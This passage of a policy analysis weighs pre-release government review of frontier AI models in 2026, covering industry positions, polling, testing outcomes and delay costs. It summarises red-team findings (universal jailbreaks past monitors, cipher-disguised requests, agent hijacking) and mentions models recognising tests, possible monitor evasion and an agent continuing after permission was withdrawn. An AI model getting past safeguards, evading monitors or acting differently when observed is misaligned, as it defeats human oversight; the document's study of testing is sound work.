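Most audit schemes, including the September accord, let a developer choose the most lenient evaluator. The Decoder reports that the June proposal would also prevent this, by having independent evaluators rated and assigned to companies. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would be unlikely to suggest such a rule.

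Anthropic warned investors in October that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Fable order and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation gave investors reason to take the warning seriously.

#### OpenAI

Altman's position has varied more. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process permanent, and it has since endorsed the audits in the FRONTIER Act. On the day of the White House lunch, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes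 sometimes not training a model".

These statements are more consistent than they seem. OpenAI now supports outside checks on how a company manages risk but opposes making companies wait for permission to launch. This position also suits a company that launches often and can easily afford auditors.

#### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

Google has given officials early access to a model and signed the September accord, but it did not sign the Paris Call in November. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. In 2023 it proposed licences for developers of highly capable models. Both companies have testing agreements with CAISI, so cooperating with the government's testers evidently doesn't commit a company to signing every later pledge.

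Meta had no such agreement in June. By September, Zuckerberg was describing layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He had played down the largest dangers two weeks earlier, so he may have changed what he will sign more than what he believes. Huang holds much the same view. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips and publishes open-weight models, and strict review could hurt it in both areas.

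Musk's record is mixed. He supported California's 2024 safety bill, which most of the industry opposed, and joined the calls for caution this September, but his company xAI has sued to overturn other state AI laws.

Some people changed their position when they saw what new models could do. The table gives the clearest shifts.

| | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | January 2025: ended Biden's reporting duty | June 2026: set up voluntary review, then forced two models offline |
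| Anthropic | January 2026: asked for transparency rules first | June 2026: asked for a federal power to block models |
| OpenAI | May 2023: suggested a licensing agency | May 2025: called required approval "disastrous" |
| Meta | June 2026: had no testing agreement with CAISI | September 2026: promised outside audits |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | September 2024: vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" | November 2026: published a plan that includes one |

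### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement attacking the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

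The signers include both the founder of PauseAI, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed, as did the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Harvard law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

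Some of the charges are well founded. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. It also privately showed lawmakers a draft bill that set a higher bar for blocking a model than it had proposed in public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked in October why anyone should trust the company after that.

Amodei's answer to Calvin also addresses the statement's main charge. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), he said Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for everyone. In an older text quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic called this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers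 in front.

The bet depends on rivals copying the good behaviour as well as the pace. Some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI set up an early-access programme for defenders much like Anthropic's, and in September it held back a model it considered unsafe. On November 30 Anthropic postponed its next training run. A company focused only on winning would be unlikely to do that days after its stock market debut. But the dropped promise to pause is evidence against the bet, because it was the only commitment that would have held even if no other company followed.

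The statement is less useful as a guide to policy. It doesn't specify what should replace Anthropic's approach, and it would have lost half its signers if it had.

### Open-weight developers, investors and civil-liberties groups

Developers of open-weight models object that a law requiring staged release or the ability to recall a model would amount to a ban on publishing. Many of them also fear concentrated power more than misuse, and would rather let anyone inspect and run a strong model than have three companies and a government decide who may. The weakness in their argument is that the criminals British officials tracked this autumn mostly used cheap open models.

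Venture investors make a related argument that start-ups, unlike companies with thousands of staff, can't spare a team to deal with officials. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as most of the bills do, but a weaker reason to exempt large ones.

Safety organisations also disagree with each other. Some want better tests and a stronger CAISI. Others have given up on company-by-company review. The Team Human campaign, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, instead demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

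In September more than 25 groups from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking for the text of the review framework. According to Stan, the leaders were Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Free-market critics such as Neil Chilson had made the same demand. People who want more review need the text to judge whether the review is any good, while those who want less need it to see how far officials have gone, so their agreement on publication is little evidence of what either side would do with the framework afterwards.

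People also use the word "review" for different arrangements. The reviewers can be officials working under unpublished rules, auditors hired by the companies, or private firms licensed by the government. Supporters of each arrangement want outside checks, but they disagree about whether an official, a judge or the company should decide on a launch.

### Election money

The largest known AI campaign fund, Leading the Future, favors lighter rules. It is a group of political committees that started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It wants one national framework instead of state laws, and argues that heavy regulation would give China the lead. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25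 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political fund, in 2025. A year later, Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. One of the group's leaders is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The *New York Times* reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

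Anthropic's donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. The two leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, each spent around $3 million on ordinary lobbying in Washington in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million, although it lobbies on many other subjects.

### What does the public want?

Americans favour caution by large margins, at least when a pollster asks in general terms.

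In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans, a much smaller gap than on most political questions.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21% said too far.

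The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 about AI that exceeds human abilities. A combined 64 percent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in that answer.

Question wording matters much more than chance with samples this large. The standard error formula puts the uncertainty in Gallup's 80% at less than one percentage point. But Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone likes, and it didn't ask people to give up any particular product. All three surveys also predate Mythos and the Fable order, so none of them measures support for the kind of review the government now carries out.

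Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves. That result is awkward for both the White House and its critics, because officials run the review framework and companies pick the auditors under the accord.

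## Does pre-release review reduce risk, and what does it cost?

Outside testing has led companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, but there is no public evidence that reviewing a model before release has prevented a serious attack. The delays the US government has requested have been short so far. A full 30-day review of every new model could take up about half the time between one company's launches, or less if it ran alongside the company's own tests.

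### What would count as success?

Nobody can directly measure how much harm pre-release review prevents, because each model launches only once, either with review or without it. Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones doesn't help much, since governments test the most capable models, which are also the most likely to cause harm. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence that review works, because disasters are rare even without review.

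Smaller signs of success are easier to observe. UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it works with companies to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The best evidence for the second purpose would be a fault that the developer missed, an outsider found, and the developer fixed before launch. Early access for defenders succeeds if they use the time to repair flaws in their software as well as find them.

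### Faults that outsiders found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the best-documented case. UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again.

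UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring system, and others described configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without moderation. A company's own staff can easily overlook mistakes like these because they know how the system is supposed to work.

By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. A universal jailbreak was still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the user. OpenAI doesn't say which fixes it made before each launch, so it is unclear how many of the reports led to fixes in time.

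Private testers found problems in ChatGPT Agent too. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attempted 110 attacks on it. Sixteen of these attempts crossed OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company fixed the problems before launch. OpenAI recruited the researchers itself, so companies can get useful outside testing without government involvement.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise harmful requests with ciphers, and Anthropic changed the architecture of its safeguards as a result.

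CAISI's best-known discovery is weaker evidence for pre-release review. ChatGPT Agent can operate a web browser and read connected accounts such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but they then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

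CAISI found the flaws after OpenAI had released the product, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Early access had only helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked. The case supports OpenAI's conclusion that ongoing collaboration can be more useful than a single round of testing before a launch.

Safeguards have improved overall. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one model that took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, for certain kinds of request, as another released six months earlier. Government testing accounts for some of this improvement, but probably not most of it, because the companies also spend heavily on their own research.

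The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, The Decoder reports, and they broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round. Testing therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. That should stop many ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service has the resources to keep trying.

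### What defenders did with early access

Early access has helped defenders find flaws. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Many still needed checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that people had confirmed 1,726 as real.

Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97. In its public record of these findings, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed flaws by November 2 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without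 one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Some of those flaws were new in November, so nobody could expect fixes for all of them yet. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached maintainers, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic says that people have to check each finding independently before disclosing it, and that this is the slowest step.

Companies with their own security teams did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times the number its earlier tools had found, according to SecurityPal (2026). OpenAI has tried to give volunteers similar help through its Patch the Planet initiative, which proposes fixes because these save volunteers more time than additional bug reports do. CyberMaterial reports that the initiative produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week, and that security researchers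 removed false and duplicate reports before maintainers saw them.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic now publishes details of a flaw once its disclosure period has ended, which partly addresses the lack of details, but his complaint about patching is still largely right.

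Government review contributed little to these repairs. Anthropic decided two months before the June order to give defenders access to Mythos Preview first, and the White House then opposed extending access to about 70 more organisations.

### What review can miss

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or extra software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore calls test results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". UK AISI couldn't complete all its planned tests of whether Astra might evade monitoring, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A cautious developer can respond by strengthening safeguards before a model clearly reaches the dangerous level, as OpenAI does for biological risk. This leads to more false alarms,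 but a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so reviewers need other evidence too, such as records of ordinary use.

Thirty days is enough to run many hacking tests, because they need only computers. It is too short for a careful study of whether a model helps inexperienced people do dangerous laboratory work, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for experiments to finish. Officials could start these studies earlier, on an unfinished model, and use the last 30 days to check what has changed. UK AISI's biological testing in 2025 lasted about three months and wasn't tied to one launch.

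Models also change after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July and launched new versions of Sol and Luna with the same safeguards in August. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, the company launched "dots", always-on agents that use Astra to work through a person's email and other tools. An always-on agent can cause problems that would not arise in a short conversation, for example by continuing a task after someone has withdrawn permission. OpenAI tested this by changing the task or the permissions partway through, and the agents behaved acceptably in 45 of 49 cases.

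Repeating a 30-day review for every update would be impractical. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers change their models almost weekly. A better rule would require another review only after a large new round of training, or when a new product gives the model much more freedom to act. CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release.

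The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, shows why reviewing only the public version of a model isn't enough. After running tests on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, a reviewer could have approved the public version while a less protected one was running inside the company.

Outsiders can examine internal use, though in this case they did so only after the accident. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. Officials could ask for similar access before anything goes wrong, but the June order contains little about what a company does with a model before its partners get it.

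Open-weight models are the largest gap. The US framework exempts them, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Ball points out that anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. Stronger safeguards are the best-supported benefit of outside testing, and for these models that benefit mostly disappears.

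The best open-weight models are months behind, and many come from China, where developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American test. Defenders of the exemption can cite both facts, but neither is a reason not to test a very capable American open model while its developer can still hold it back.

### How costly is a 30-day delay?

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly new models appear. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between. Those four launches spanned 182 days, with an average of about 61 days between them. Anthropic took 63 days to go from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind, or roughly 122 to 183 days.

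The table compares these periods with four possible delays. It assumes that the company would otherwise have launched to everyone at once. Except where the table mentions overlap, it also assumes that the model was ready when the delay began.

| Delay | Days | Share of the 61-day interval | Share of the open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review that overlaps with 23 days of private testing | 7 | 12% | 4–6% |
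| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 13 | 21% | 7–11% |
| 30-day review with no overlap | 30 | 49% | 16–25% |
| 30-day review, then 29 days of partner access | 59 | 97% | 32–48% |

How long a government review delays a launch depends heavily on how much it overlaps with private testing. Private testers had GPT-5.6 for 23 days before the preview, so officials who started a week before them could have had their 30 days without delaying the launch. If officials had started a week late, or asked for a nearly finished model before one existed, the delay would have been longer.

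A fixed delay wouldn't make new models appear less often. If every OpenAI launch came 30 days later, there would still be one about every 61 days, but for roughly half the time customers would be using an older model while a better one was ready. Hospitals and laboratories would lose out during those delays, and their losses would be harder to notice than an attack.

The effect on America's lead is less clear. If open-weight developers catch up partly by training on the answers of public models, delaying a launch delays them too. If they make progress independently, a 30-day delay could erase up to a quarter of the American company's lead. The government and the developer would have the model in the meantime, so the loss would be more commercial than military. A delay that applied equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave their order mostly unchanged.

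Pre-release review may not give defenders enough time to fix flaws. If partners get a model 29 days before the public, they have about five to seven months before open-weight models catch up. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, only 12% of the flaws the company had disclosed in open-source software had known fixes. Paying more people to check and repair flaws would probably protect the public more than extending the review by another month.

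### Costs that don't appear in the calendar

The Fable order did more damage than a planned delay of the same length would have. Customers who had already built Fable 5 into their work lost it overnight, and foreign users learned that the US government could cut them off because of their nationality. Careful businesses now have to keep a second supplier ready.

Some foreign customers may prefer an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the shutdown. Mowshowitz doubted in *AI #173* that it could match frontier models at coding, which would limit its appeal for now.

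He also argued that the government was asking Anthropic for the impossible. He said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix insecure code, and that a model that can fix code necessarily reveals where the code is weak. Anthropic's new classifier showed that a narrow repair was possible, but it also interrupted ordinary users' harmless programming more often. GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards have the same drawback. They block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledges that they can interfere with legitimate work.

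Review also favours large companies, which can spare engineers and computing power for government testers. A company with 50 employees would find this much harder.

Political favouritism is harder to measure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly known to have faced US limits on a launch, and two cases are too few to test statistically for bias. Officials could publish the time each review took, the reason for any delay and the number of proposed partners they rejected. This would make abuse easier to detect without revealing how to carry out an attack.

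### Would something else work better?

Aviation is a useful comparison because its regulators don't rely on a single approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, separately approves the manufacturer's production system, and can order repairs to aircraft already in service. American reviewers of AI have concentrated on the model just before launch and looked much less at the company behind it. Drug approval is a less useful comparison because a pill stays the same after its trials, while an AI model may change within weeks.

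#### Reviewing the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. The rules might apply to a company because of its annual spending on AI research, for example. Regulators could then examine things that no model test covers, such as how the company protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

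They argue in part that rules based on training computation miss some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This objection is weaker against the US framework, which measures hacking ability directly. But they also argue that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, before there is a finished model to review, and this objection applies fully to the US framework.

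Company-wide rules would have been more likely than a launch review to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. But a small company with an efficient new method could build a dangerous model without spending enough for the rules to apply, so governments would still need some way to test that model.

#### Private evaluators and liability

Ball's proposal for private governance would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose verifiers on the largest companies. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

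Competing evaluators could adapt faster than a government agency, but they could also compete by being lenient. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. If those failed and an evaluator missed a danger, the victims would also find it hard to sue the developer.

Ordinary liability avoids that problem by leaving developers open to lawsuits. It doesn't require officials to predict which model will cause harm, and it gives the company, which knows the model best, a financial reason to be careful. But it works badly for disasters, because a developer worth $20 billion that caused $100 billion in damage could pay at most a fifth of it, and victims of a cyberattack might never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

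#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring catches problems that appear only when millions of people use a model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's automated monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in hacking. OpenAI argues that the monitors get more than one chance to catch a serious attack because it takes dozens or hundreds of steps. After catching one, the company can ban the user or repair the safeguard.

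Governments could support monitoring by requiring prompt incident reports and continuing their own tests after launch. Monitoring will still come too late if an attacker needs to succeed only once. It also depends on the model running on the developer's servers, so it doesn't help with an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.
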